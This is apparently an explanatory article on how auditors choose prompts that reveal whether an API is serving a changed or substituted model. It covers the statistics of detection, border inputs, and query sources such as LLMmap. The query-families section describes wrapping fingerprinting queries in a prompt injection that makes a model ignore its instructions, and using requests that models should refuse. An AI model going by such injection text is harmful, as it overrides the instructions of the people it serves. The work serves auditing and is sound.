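# Choosing prompts that tell two versions of a black-box generative model apart

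## Telling two versions of a model apart from their answers

A generative model is a program that turns a prompt into text or an image. Most people who use a large model don't have a copy of it. They send prompts to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API), get answers back and pay by use. They have little more than the company's word that the model behind the API is the one they tested last month, or the one named on the invoice. They can check only by sending prompts and studying the answers. Since most prompts get much the same answers from two versions of a model, someone who chooses prompts carelessly can spend a large budget without learning whether the model is the one they expected.

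The *auditor* is whoever runs such a check. The *reference version* is the model as it was, or as the operator claims it to be, and the *suspect version* is the model the operator serves now. A *query* is one prompt sent once, and its answer, so sending the same prompt three times counts as three queries. The *query budget* is the number of queries the auditor can make.

### Why models change without notice

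Operators alter models for ordinary reasons. They fine-tune them, training them further on new examples. They quantise them, storing the weights (the numbers set by training) at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but perhaps a little worse. They rewrite the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's input. Some may sell a cheap model under the name of a more expensive one. Changes can also be unintended, as when the software that distributes requests among servers malfunctions.

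Differences between versions of a served model are not rare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had no ground truth to check these against, and the providers they asked did not confirm any details. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

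Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that affected its Claude models and overlapped in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model reads and writes. This fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more traffic, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so the reply to an English question might include a Thai word. The third, a compiler bug, could exclude the most likely token from consideration.

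Users complained from early August, but for weeks Anthropic took their reports for normal variation in feedback. The company's own evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside auditor might also have needed many queries to find the fault. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, someone sending 100 independent queries had a 45% chance of never reaching a misconfigured server. Requests were not fully independent either, because the routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too.

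Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case that involved a change to the system prompt rather than a server fault. On 16 April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, asking for shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the line on 20 April. The API was unaffected, so an auditor could have detected the change only by testing through Claude Code.

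A test of a black-box model always covers more than its weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a proposal for checking vendors' APIs, defines the thing under test as a "served model instance", which consists of the model family and version, numerical precision, serving parameters and the behaviour of the surrounding API. No one can prove from the text alone which of these has changed, or whether the change was deliberate.

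### The question as a hypothesis test

The auditor tests the null hypothesis, $H_0$, that the two versions are the same against the alternative, $H_1$, that they differ. The auditor reduces the collected answers to one score, which tends to be higher when the versions differ, and reports a change if the score passes a threshold fixed beforehand.

The test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of change when there is none, and its probability is the *false-alarm rate*. A missed change is a failure to report a real one. The test's *power* is the probability that it reports a change when there is one. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power, so neither figure means much alone. For example, an auditor who never reports a change has a false-alarm rate of zero, but also zero power. Auditors usually cap the false-alarm rate (Gao and colleagues cap it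 at 5%) and then seek as much power as the budget allows. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), whose method *KBF* audits resellers of model access, give priority to avoiding false alarms because wrongly accusing an honest provider is a serious mistake.

A third measure, the *AUC*, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but less useful to an auditor who must keep false alarms very rare, because two methods with the same AUC can differ a lot in power at very low false-alarm rates.

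There is more room for dispute in what "the same model" means. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, write the null as

$$P_{\text{sus}}(\cdot \mid x,c) = P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,c)$$

for every prompt $x$ and requested configuration $c$ in a fixed list: the suspect and the reference must give each possible answer with the same probability. That is a claim about answers to the listed prompts. If the auditor finds no difference, the versions may still part ways on a prompt outside the list, which is one more reason to choose the list with care.

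It is also so strict that honest providers can fail it, because they set their own temperatures, add default system prompts and penalize repetition, usually without documenting this. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests a composite null hypothesis, under which the provider is honest if any configuration in a pool of legitimate ones could have produced the answers. One model developer's own endpoint appears to apply a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already occurred, and it passes the audit only because the pool includes such penalties.

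The more behaviour an auditor accepts as "the same", the further a changed model must stray before a test detects it. In the short-answer experiments of *API-TAIL*, two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power against a provider that replaced one answer in ten with a cheaper model's, given 200 queries and a threshold loose enough to accept all the legitimate configurations. *API-TAIL* proposes a rival method and adapts both tests for the comparison, so the result may understate their power, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

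### Why one differing answer proves nothing

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ it knows, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at $T=1$, 62% at $T=2$ and over 99% at $T=0.2$. The model almost always picks the most likely token at a low temperature and chooses more evenly among the tokens at a high one.

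Suppose the reference version answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers from this version will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$. Now suppose the suspect version says "yes" only half the time, which is a large change. An answer from each version will then disagree with probability 50%. A mismatch is only 1.19 times as likely when the model has changed as when it hasn't, so an auditor learns almost nothing from seeing one.

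Counting answers over repeated queries works better. An auditor who already knows the 70% figure can send the prompt to the suspect version ten times and report a change if five or fewer answers are "yes". This test has a false-alarm rate of 15% and a power of 62%. With 100 queries and a cutoff of 60, the figures are about 2% and 98%.

A *discriminating prompt* is one whose answers are distributed differently under the two versions, by more than the ordinary variation of either. The larger this difference, commonly measured by KL divergence or total variation distance, the fewer times the auditor needs to repeat the prompt. If both versions in the example had said "yes" 70% of the time, a thousand queries would not have told them apart.

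Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but APIs still give varying answers to identical prompts, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that researchers at that AI company sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model and got 80 distinct answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers varied because the number of other requests the server was processing at the same time changed how it rounded its arithmetic.

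### What the auditor can see

Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. With *black-box access*, they see only its answers. With *grey-box access*, they also see token probabilities, which the software used to draw each token, or at least those for the few most likely tokens. With *white-box access*, they see the model's weights. Token probabilities are a feature of language models, so someone auditing a text-to-image service normally sees only the pictures.

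Grey-box access to a model's log probabilities can make two versions much easier and cheaper to tell apart. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent language models a one-letter prompt, "x", asked for a single token, and compared the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens over ten queries to each version. On a benchmark of small, deliberately subtle changes, they reached an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the black-box test of Gao and colleagues. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with the black-box test. But only 23% of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities.

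Everyone else has only the model's answers, so the choice of prompts matters more. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.90 on an extended version of that benchmark using output tokens alone, at a cost of about $2.20 a year. They did this largely by picking prompts for which two tokens were nearly tied as the most likely first token.

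### Detecting any change, or recognising a known model

*Change detection* and *fingerprinting* look alike but call for opposite prompts. In change detection, any difference counts, however small, whereas the aim of fingerprinting is to recognise which known model is answering despite small alterations.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a fingerprinting tool for security testers who want to know which language model an application uses. A good prompt for this purpose gets very different answers from different models, but consistent answers from the same model regardless of its system prompt, sampling settings or surrounding software. Asking about the size of the model's training set often works because the answer, even if made up, tends to be specific to the version. With eight queries, the tool distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

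Requiring a prompt's answers to be stable hinders change detection. A prompt whose answer flips after a single step of fine-tuning is ideal for someone monitoring an API, but useless to someone who wants to recognise the model after its owner has fine-tuned it. In the Claude Code episode of April 2026, for example, a change detector querying the model through that product should have reported the new system prompt, while a fingerprinting tool should have ignored it.

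The right task depends on which changes would harm the auditor. A researcher who needs to reproduce last year's experiment cares about any systematic shift, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that providers should disclose all such shifts. A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping in a cheaper model does not want to be alerted when the default temperature changes. Fang and colleagues aim between the two, with prompts that should detect a cheaper substitute but not changes to wrappers or settings.

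### What the auditor has to compare with

How an auditor can choose prompts depends mostly on which version is within reach, and when.

Telling two versions apart is easiest when the auditor can query both now. A reseller's customer, for example, can often send the same prompts to the developer's official API. The auditor can then try a large pool of candidate prompts using *pilot queries*, which are queries for choosing prompts before or apart from the final test, and drop the prompts that both versions answer alike. This allows the final test to be small. Miao and colleagues need 250 queries to the reseller, spread over five prompts such as a request to pick a random number from a set. For the four models they priced, these queries cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

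An auditor who wants to detect a future update cannot query the suspect version yet, so they must use the reference version alone to find prompts that would be sensitive to almost any change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues record 50 answers to each chosen prompt at the start and ask for three more at every later check. This can show that an API has changed since the first day, but not that it served the right model then. Fang and colleagues also object that resellers switch suppliers and settings too often for anyone to build a stable history of the claimed model.

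If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run the reference version privately, generate as many reference answers as the hardware allows, and compute the probability that the reference version assigns to any answer from the suspect version. The auditor then has white-box access to the reference version but only black-box access to the suspect one. *API-TAIL* relies on this setup, and an audit of 200 queries costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Auditors cannot use this approach for closed models such as Claude.

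Lastly, the auditor can take a collection of labelled models, such as the 42 used by Pasquini and colleagues, and choose the set of prompts that best separates them, hoping it will also separate the suspect version from the reference version. This approach is weakest when the suspect version is unlike any model in the collection. Fang and colleagues add that methods of this type return a label or a distance with no bound on how often they will flag an honest endpoint, and that an operator who recognises a fixed list of prompts can forward only those to the genuine model.

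## Why some prompts reveal a change and others do not

An auditor who has a collection of labelled models can measure how much prompts differ in what they reveal. Some of the clearest measurements come from research on cheating in public leaderboards for text-to-image models. Visitors to these leaderboards compare pictures that two unnamed models made from the same prompt, and vote for the better one. Anyone who can recognise the models can vote for a favourite whenever it appears. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to recognise the models, and scored each prompt by how well it separates them.

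### Scoring a prompt by nearest neighbours

The researchers ran 280 prompts from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, through 19 models from OpenAI, Midjourney, Stability AI and others. Each model made several images from each prompt, for a total of over 150,000 images.

No two of these images match pixel for pixel, so counting identical answers is no use. The researchers instead used CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), with similar images getting nearby embeddings. They then computed a *distinguishability score* for each prompt:

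1. Every model makes $k$ images from prompt $i$, and CLIP computes their embeddings.
2. For each image, find the nearest neighbour among all the other images made from that prompt, whichever model they came from. If the neighbour came from the same model, the image counts as correctly clustered.
3. For each model $j$, compute $\text{frac}(i,j)$, the fraction of its $k$ images that are correctly clustered.
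4. If this fraction exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$, the model counts as separable on this prompt.
5. The prompt's score is the share of models that are separable. With $|C|$ models in the collection,

$$D(i) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{frac}(i,j) > \tau\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Some prompts scored 1.0, meaning all 19 models were separable. Another scored 0.21, meaning only 4 of the 19 were, and the images from most of the models overlapped. Even at a score of 1.0, some images from different models may still mix, because each model only has to pass a threshold, and the paper does not give its value.

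To identify the model behind a new image, the researchers averaged each model's embeddings for the prompt and picked the model whose average was closest. When the leaderboard chose the prompt, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They then drew five prompts at random from those scoring 1.0. For each prompt, they ran 100 trials, each time generating an image with a randomly chosen model and trying to identify that model. Accuracy rose to nearly 99%. However, the prompts' scores came from the same 19 models, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the five prompts would separate other models.

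A follow-up, *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026), used 22 models and 30 images for each prompt and model. Accuracy in identifying the model was 91% on the leaderboard's prompts and 100% on 30 prompts that scored 1. In a much larger experiment on which subjects score well, the team sorted about two million prompts written by Midjourney users into 920 groups, took 15 prompts from each and had 11 models make 15 images per prompt. Oil paintings and anime portraits tended to score high, while city streets, landscapes and logos scored low.

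A prompt scores well when images from different models differ and images from the same model resemble one another. One high-scoring prompt asked for a foggy winter lake surrounded by forest, in the style of a named painter. Each model produced much the same picture every time, so the differences between models stood out. Generic prompts reveal less because they leave each model more freedom, which makes its own images vary more. Such a prompt might bring out larger differences between models and still score badly.

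How much images vary also depends on the model. Naseh and colleagues tested whether they could recognise a model's images using only examples from that model, much as an auditor with only the reference version would have to. On the same 280 prompts, the AUC was 0.997 for SDXL Turbo and 0.717 for Qwen-Image. A prompt that works well for auditing one model may therefore work poorly for another.

Choosing prompts also helps with language models, though the evidence is more limited. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tried to detect applications that had copied someone else's system prompt. A rule for selecting queries added 0.120 to the AUC in comparisons across different models, where the average was 0.725.

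The models in these experiments differ more than two versions of one model usually do. The closest case to a version change in the 2025 study is a pair of Stable Diffusion 3.5 models of different sizes, which Naseh and colleagues confused only about 3% of the time. That is encouraging for an auditor who suspects a substitution, but two versions that differ only by light fine-tuning would probably be much harder to tell apart.

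### How much evidence one answer gives

The distinguishability score ranks prompts, but an auditor also needs to know how many queries a prompt will take to tell the two versions apart. This depends on how much their answer distributions differ.

Suppose the auditor gets a single answer, $y$, and thinks it equally likely to have come from either version. The best guess is whichever version gives that answer more often, and it is right with probability

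$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P_{\text{ref}}(y) - P_{\text{sus}}(y)\right|$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the earlier yes/no example, where the probabilities of "yes" are 70% and 50%, TV is 0.2. An auditor who guesses "reference" after a "yes" and "suspect" after a "no" will be right 60% of the time.

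Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, defines a guesser's *distinguishing advantage* as the distance between its probability of being right and one half. A guesser that sees one answer can have an advantage of at most TV/2. An actual guesser may fall short of that limit, so a low measured advantage might only mean that the guesser was bad at the task.

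For many answers, the more useful measure is the *KL divergence*:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P_{\text{sus}}(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how strongly answer $y$ favours the reference version over the suspect one, and KL is its average over answers that really do come from the reference version. An auditor misses a change when the suspect version's answers happen to look like the reference version's. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the probability of this shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\,\text{KL}}$ over $n$ answers. To bring it down to $b$, the auditor therefore needs about

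$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/b)}{\text{KL}}$$

queries. For a 1% chance of missing the change, that is about 92 queries if KL is 0.05 and 9 if it is 0.5.

The rule is accurate for large numbers of queries but underestimates how many are needed when the budget is small. In the yes/no example, KL is 0.082, so the rule gives 56 queries, but the auditor would need between 90 and 100 to keep false alarms to 5% as well. The rule is still good for comparing prompts, because a prompt with ten times the KL needs about a tenth of the queries.

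Total variation (TV) distance can be misleading here, because two prompts with the same TV distance can require very different numbers of queries. Suppose the reference version answers "yes" to one prompt half the time and the suspect version does so 60% of the time. On a second prompt, the suspect version gives a particular answer 10% of the time and the reference version never gives it. The TV distance is 0.1 for both prompts, so a single answer to either is equally useful for guessing which version produced it. But the rule gives about 226 queries for the first prompt and 44 for the second, because seeing the impossible answer once is enough to identify the suspect version. The stray Thai words in some of Claude's English replies in 2025 were nearly this kind of evidence.

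Evidence from independent answers adds up, so the number of queries a test needs depends on the average KL divergence per query. If only one prompt in ten is informative and the auditor spreads queries evenly over all ten, that average is a tenth of the informative prompt's KL divergence, and the test needs ten times as many queries as it would with that prompt alone.

### What makes a prompt sensitive to a small change

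An auditor waiting for a future update cannot calculate KL because there is no suspect version yet. But Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues work out what sort of prompt will be sensitive to a change. They assume that the change is small, that the auditor looks only at the first token of each answer, and that the answers are independent of one another.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters (its weights). A change moves them to $\theta + \varepsilon h$, where $h$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is its size. The signal is the resulting change in the first token's probabilities, which is about $\varepsilon J h$. Here $J$ is the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each token's probability changes as each parameter changes.

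The noise comes from sampling. Even if nothing has changed, the frequencies of the tokens in $n$ answers will scatter around their true probabilities $p$. The size of the scatter depends on the matrix $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, which holds the variances and covariances for a single answer (leaving out one token, whose probability follows from the rest). Weighing signal against noise gives a squared signal-to-noise ratio:

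$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = h^{\top} J^{\top} F^{-1} J\, h$$

Everything about the prompt that matters to the test is in this one number. If the auditor allows a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the best possible test misses the change with probability

$$\Phi\left(z_\alpha - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\text{SNR}(h)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for $\alpha$ = 5%). The result is exact only in the limit where the change shrinks as the number of answers grows, at a rate that keeps detection from becoming either certain or impossible.

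The quantity $\varepsilon^2\,\text{SNR}^2(h)$ is the information per answer, and for small changes it is twice the KL divergence. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the auditor needs $8.56/(\varepsilon^2\,\text{SNR}^2(h))$ queries, so halving the size of the change quadruples the number of queries.

So far this would apply to anything that gives random answers from a finite list. For language models, Chauvin and colleagues use the formula that turns token scores into probabilities at temperature $T$ to rewrite the ratio as

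$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\; h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z\, h$$

Here $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the scores rather than the probabilities, and $\Sigma(p)$ is the same kind of matrix as $F$ but includes every token. The vector $J_z h$ gives the rate at which the change moves each token's score. Multiplying $\Sigma(p)$ by this vector on both sides gives the variance of those rates, with each token weighted by its probability. A change that raises every score equally has zero variance and cannot be detected, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A change that moves only the scores of very unlikely tokens adds almost nothing to the variance.

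Temperature has two opposing effects in this formula. Lowering it makes $1/T^2$ larger, which magnifies any movement in the scores. It also concentrates the probability on the likeliest token, which reduces the variance. Which effect wins depends on whether the model has a clear favourite:

- If one token has the highest score, $\text{SNR}^2(h)$ goes to zero as the temperature goes to zero. The probability of any other token shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ can grow.
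- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, $\text{SNR}^2(h)$ goes to infinity, for almost every direction of change. The tied tokens keep equal shares of the probability however low the temperature, so the variance settles at a positive value while $1/T^2$ keeps growing.

A prompt with such a tie, or a near-tie, is a *border input*. Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, although these should be very rare because scores can in principle take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to nondeterminism in the software that runs the models.

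### A worked case with two tokens

The theorem is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming first, and the score of the likelier one is higher by a gap $g$. Its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Now a small change to the model shifts the gap by $d$. The probability moves by about $p(1-p)\,d/T$. A single answer, counted as 1 for the likelier token and 0 for the other, has variance $p(1-p)$. Squaring the movement and dividing by the variance gives the information per answer:

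$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

The table uses $d = 0.02$, a very small shift that would turn a 50–50 split into 50.5–49.5 at $T=1$. It gives the number of answers needed from the suspect version for a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, assuming the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly and knows which way the gap will move.

| Gap between the top two scores | Answers needed at $T=1$ | Answers needed at $T=0.1$ |
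|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 86,000 | 860 |
| 0.1 | 86,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 91,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 109,000 | 4.7 million |

At a temperature of 1, whether the model is undecided between two tokens hardly affects how many answers an auditor needs to detect a shift in its logits. A tied prompt needs only about a fifth fewer answers than one with a logit gap of 1, and both need too many to be practical. At a temperature of 0.1, the same shift changes the tied prompt's split from 50–50 to 55–45, which the auditor can detect with 860 answers. With a gap of 1, the less likely token now appears about once in 22,000 answers, and the shift changes that rate by only about a fifth, so the auditor needs millions of answers to see the token often enough.

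An undecided prompt and a low temperature therefore help much more together than either does alone. An auditor who can only query at $T=1$ gains little by searching for ties, and lowering the temperature on a carelessly chosen prompt can make the test far worse. With a gap of 1, the best temperature is about 0.42, and even then the test needs about 49,000 answers. The second row of the table shows that a near-tie works almost as well as an exact tie.

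The information per answer cannot really be infinite, because these figures assume that the shift has a small effect, and at a low enough temperature even a tiny shift has a large one. At $T=0.01$, a shift of 0.02 turns the tied prompt's even split into 88–12, and about ten answers are enough to detect the change. Near zero, the suspect version would give the same token every time. The auditor would still need about six answers to be sure of this, because a model that remains tied gives six identical answers in a row 3% of the time.

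To catch a large change, such as a reseller swapping in a cheaper model, few prompts work better than one for which the two models have different clear favourites. A swap like this will move some gaps by several units. If one token leads by 3 in the reference version and the other leads by 3 in the suspect version, each version gives its own answer almost every time at a low temperature, and one query is close to conclusive. The theorem's first case, which suggests that a prompt with a clear favourite is worthless, applies only to changes too small to replace the favourite.

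Looking only at the first token keeps each query cheap and the mathematics manageable, but it ignores any evidence in the rest of the answer. A model may begin its answers identically before and after a change but continue them differently. Chauvin and colleagues leave longer answers out of the theory because each token depends on the ones before it.

Answers to queries sent in a burst might also be correlated. Server load affects the rounding that breaks a tie, so the tie may break the same way for all of them, and 860 answers would then provide less evidence than the table implies.

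### Why no prompt is sensitive to everything

The direction of the change, $h$, appears in every version of the formula, so a prompt's sensitivity depends on which change is being detected. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are tied for the top score on one prompt, and "Sure" and "Certainly" are tied on another. Fine-tuning that makes the model more sceptical might shift the gap between the scores by 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.002 on the second. Since the information is proportional to the square of the shift, the second prompt would need 100 times as many answers, or about 86,000 at $T=0.1$. A change to the model's tone could easily reverse the two shifts. If a change raised the scores of "Yes" and "No" by exactly the same amount, no number of answers to the first prompt would reveal it, despite the tie.

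This last case is why the theorem says "almost every direction". Chauvin and colleagues prove that a direction picked at random has zero probability of leaving the tie exactly as it was. This is because the model's final layer has separate parameters for each token, so some changes always favour one tied token over the other. The proof is sound, but it gives limited reassurance in practice because engineers do not change models in random directions, and with a finite budget a prompt whose output barely changes is as useless as one whose output doesn't change at all.

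Hasan gives some evidence of how unevenly prompts can reveal a change. The experiments use *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" from the teacher's answers. This matters for auditing because a reseller could serve a student under its teacher's name. The test set had 5,000 prompts of ten kinds, including reasoning, coding, summarising and technical questions. In the Qwen family of models, distillation raised the similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. A second language model, acting as judge, saw a teacher's answer and a student's answer to the same prompt and had to pick out the teacher's. Counting only judgments that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, distillation reduced the judge's advantage over guessing from 0.158 to 0.081, which lowered its accuracy from 66% to 58%.

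The remaining differences showed most clearly in prompts about style and format, prompts on technical subjects, and prompts that tested robustness to altered wording. An auditor who asked only general-knowledge questions would have been less likely to find them. This pattern comes from one kind of change and a judge that may miss some differences, so it doesn't show that style prompts are best in general.

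For some changes, the auditor can guess what to ask. For example, when Anthropic told Claude Code to give shorter answers, a request for an explanation could have revealed the change through the length of the answer, while a question that needs only a one-word answer would probably have shown little.

Whether a prompt is a border input depends just as strongly on the model. Chauvin and colleagues found that when two providers served the same model, a border input on one had 2.4 times the odds of being a border input on the other, compared with an ordinary prompt. Between different models, the odds ratio was only 1.07, barely better than chance. A published list of border inputs would therefore be of little use to someone auditing a different model.

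An auditor who knows which change to expect can look for prompts that are sensitive to it. Otherwise, it is safer to use several different prompts, because a change that doesn't move the gap on one may move it on another. This may partly explain why, in tests by Chauvin and colleagues, sampling ten answers to each of five border inputs detected changes better than sampling fifty answers to one.

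## Where candidate prompts come from

A selection rule can only pick prompts that are among the candidates. To get a varied set of candidates, an auditor can have people or a language model write them, or take them from existing text. These methods require at most the ability to query a model. An auditor who has the reference version's weights can also use them to compute prompts. These prompts can be far more sensitive to differences between versions, but they take more work to make and may be easier for a provider to spot.

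### Questions people write to expose a model's identity

Security testers identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network packets, because different systems reply to them differently. Pasquini and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in LLMmap. Their queries fall into five families:

- Questions about how the model was made, such as the date on which its training data ends.
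- Direct questions about identity, such as "Who created you?" Many models get this wrong, usually because their developers trained them on text from other models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi, so even a false answer can separate close relatives.
- Requests that a model should refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The wording of the refusal varies between versions but hardly at all with the system prompt.
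- Questions on charged subjects that have an expected answer, such as whether climate change is real. The answers are longer than a refusal, which leaves more to compare.
- Malformed input, such as a greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish.

System prompts can alter a model's answers, particularly to questions about identity, so the researchers wrapped some queries in a *prompt injection*, text meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. This raised accuracy by 4% for the question about the model's creator, but helped little with requests that models refuse anyway.

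The pool held about 50 queries, some written by hand and others by ChatGPT from those examples. To choose among them, the researchers started with an empty set and repeatedly added whichever query most improved a classifier's accuracy in identifying the model. Each trial addition requires training a new classifier, so picking eight queries from 50 takes about 370 training runs. The final eight include at least one from every family. The first three were enough for 90% accuracy, and accuracy levelled off after eight. A query that does badly alone can still be useful in a set. Random character strings, for example, separated few models by themselves, but certain models responded to them in distinctive ways.

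Hand-written queries also seem to carry over to new models. Pasquini and colleagues recorded answers from ten models that had not been used to choose the queries or train the classifier, and later recognised the models 81.7% of the time. For models used to choose the queries but not to train the classifier, the figure was 81.3%.

These questions suit an auditor who suspects a reseller of substituting a different model. They are less reliable when the suspect version is a modified copy of the expected model. LLMmap's worst result, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which it mostly confused with close relatives such as a fine-tuned version from Abacus AI.

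A separate experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B with five fine-tuned variants. The variant whose overall signature stayed closest to the original's had been trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Its signature barely changed because its answers to the other queries were nearly the same, although a single harmful request would probably have exposed the difference. An auditor looking for changes should therefore compare answers prompt by prompt as well as combining them into one signature.

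### Prompts written by a language model

A language model can write a pool of candidate prompts in minutes, while writing good ones by hand takes expertise. PromptLA, a method for text-to-image models, starts from 50 prompts written by a language model. For comparison with their own queries, Pasquini and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 30 questions that would reveal which model was answering, then used their usual search to choose eight. These eight were less accurate than the researchers' own eight queries but more accurate than eight chosen the same way from 30 ordinary instructions. Several of GPT-4o's questions resembled ones the researchers had written themselves.

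In that comparison, GPT-4o never found out how well its questions worked. Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar (2024), in *Hide and Seek*, added feedback. They used one copy of the language model Qwen2-72B as a prompt writer and another as a detective, and ran them in a loop:

1. The writer composes a prompt.
2. Every model in a line-up answers it. Two of these models are related: they are either identical or members of the same family.
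3. The detective reads the answers and guesses which two are related.
4. The writer receives the correct answer and the detective's guess, reviews the earlier prompts and responses, and composes the next prompt.

A run lasted at most ten rounds, and the first three did not count towards the score. The detective saw only the current round's answers, so the writer could not pass it hints. On average, the detective picked the right pair 72% of the time. A line-up of five models has ten possible pairs, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

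In the method that Iourovitski and colleagues call evolutionary, a model writes prompts, reads the results and revises its approach. It does not mutate prompts or maintain a population of competing ones. There is little evidence that the feedback helps. When the prompt-writing model found a useful pattern, it usually did so within three to five rounds, and the experiments included no comparison with prompts written without feedback. The method failed in all five attempts on Phi-2, the smallest model, which had trouble following the elaborate instructions in the prompts.

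The successful prompts were specific and set many restrictions. One asked for a 20-line poem in Shakespearean language with at least six metaphors and several required words. Naseh and colleagues also found that detailed prompts revealed more than generic ones when testing image models. However, each answer to such a prompt may run to hundreds of tokens, while a border input needs only one output token.

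An auditor who can query both versions could adapt the loop by asking the detective to tell their answers apart. The auditor would not need the weights or any advance idea of what had changed. But if the versions are so alike that the detective can only guess, the writer learns nothing from the results. The loop therefore seems better suited to detecting substitutions and heavy fine-tuning than subtle changes.

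### Prompts from ordinary text and benchmarks

An auditor can get many candidate prompts with almost no effort from collections of real or realistic requests. For text-to-image models, the auditor can use prompts from leaderboards or from Midjourney users, as Naseh and colleagues did. For language models, Pasquini and colleagues drew three random sets of 30 prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions such as summarising a paragraph or suggesting a film. Their method, LLMmap, reached 90% accuracy with enough of these prompts, but it needed only three of its specialised queries to do the same. An auditor using ordinary prompts may therefore have to send up to ten times as many.

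A provider has little chance of recognising an audit that uses everyday instructions. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated a provider that looked for answers containing model names or standard refusals and replaced them, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. They could restore most of it by switching to other families of queries, but the provider could then learn to recognise those too. It could not tamper with the answers to everyday instructions without ruining its service for everyone.

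Benchmark questions are another convenient source, but the full answers contain much more evidence than the scores. A score records only whether each answer was right, and two versions can both be right in noticeably different words. This may be one reason Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults of August 2025.

Ordinary text covers many subjects and tasks, so it is a sensible default when the auditor has no idea what might have changed. An auditor who knows more can narrow the pool, for example by matching prompts to the topic of the application under test. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead ignore meaning and search random short prompts for border inputs.

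### From sensitive images to sensitive prompts

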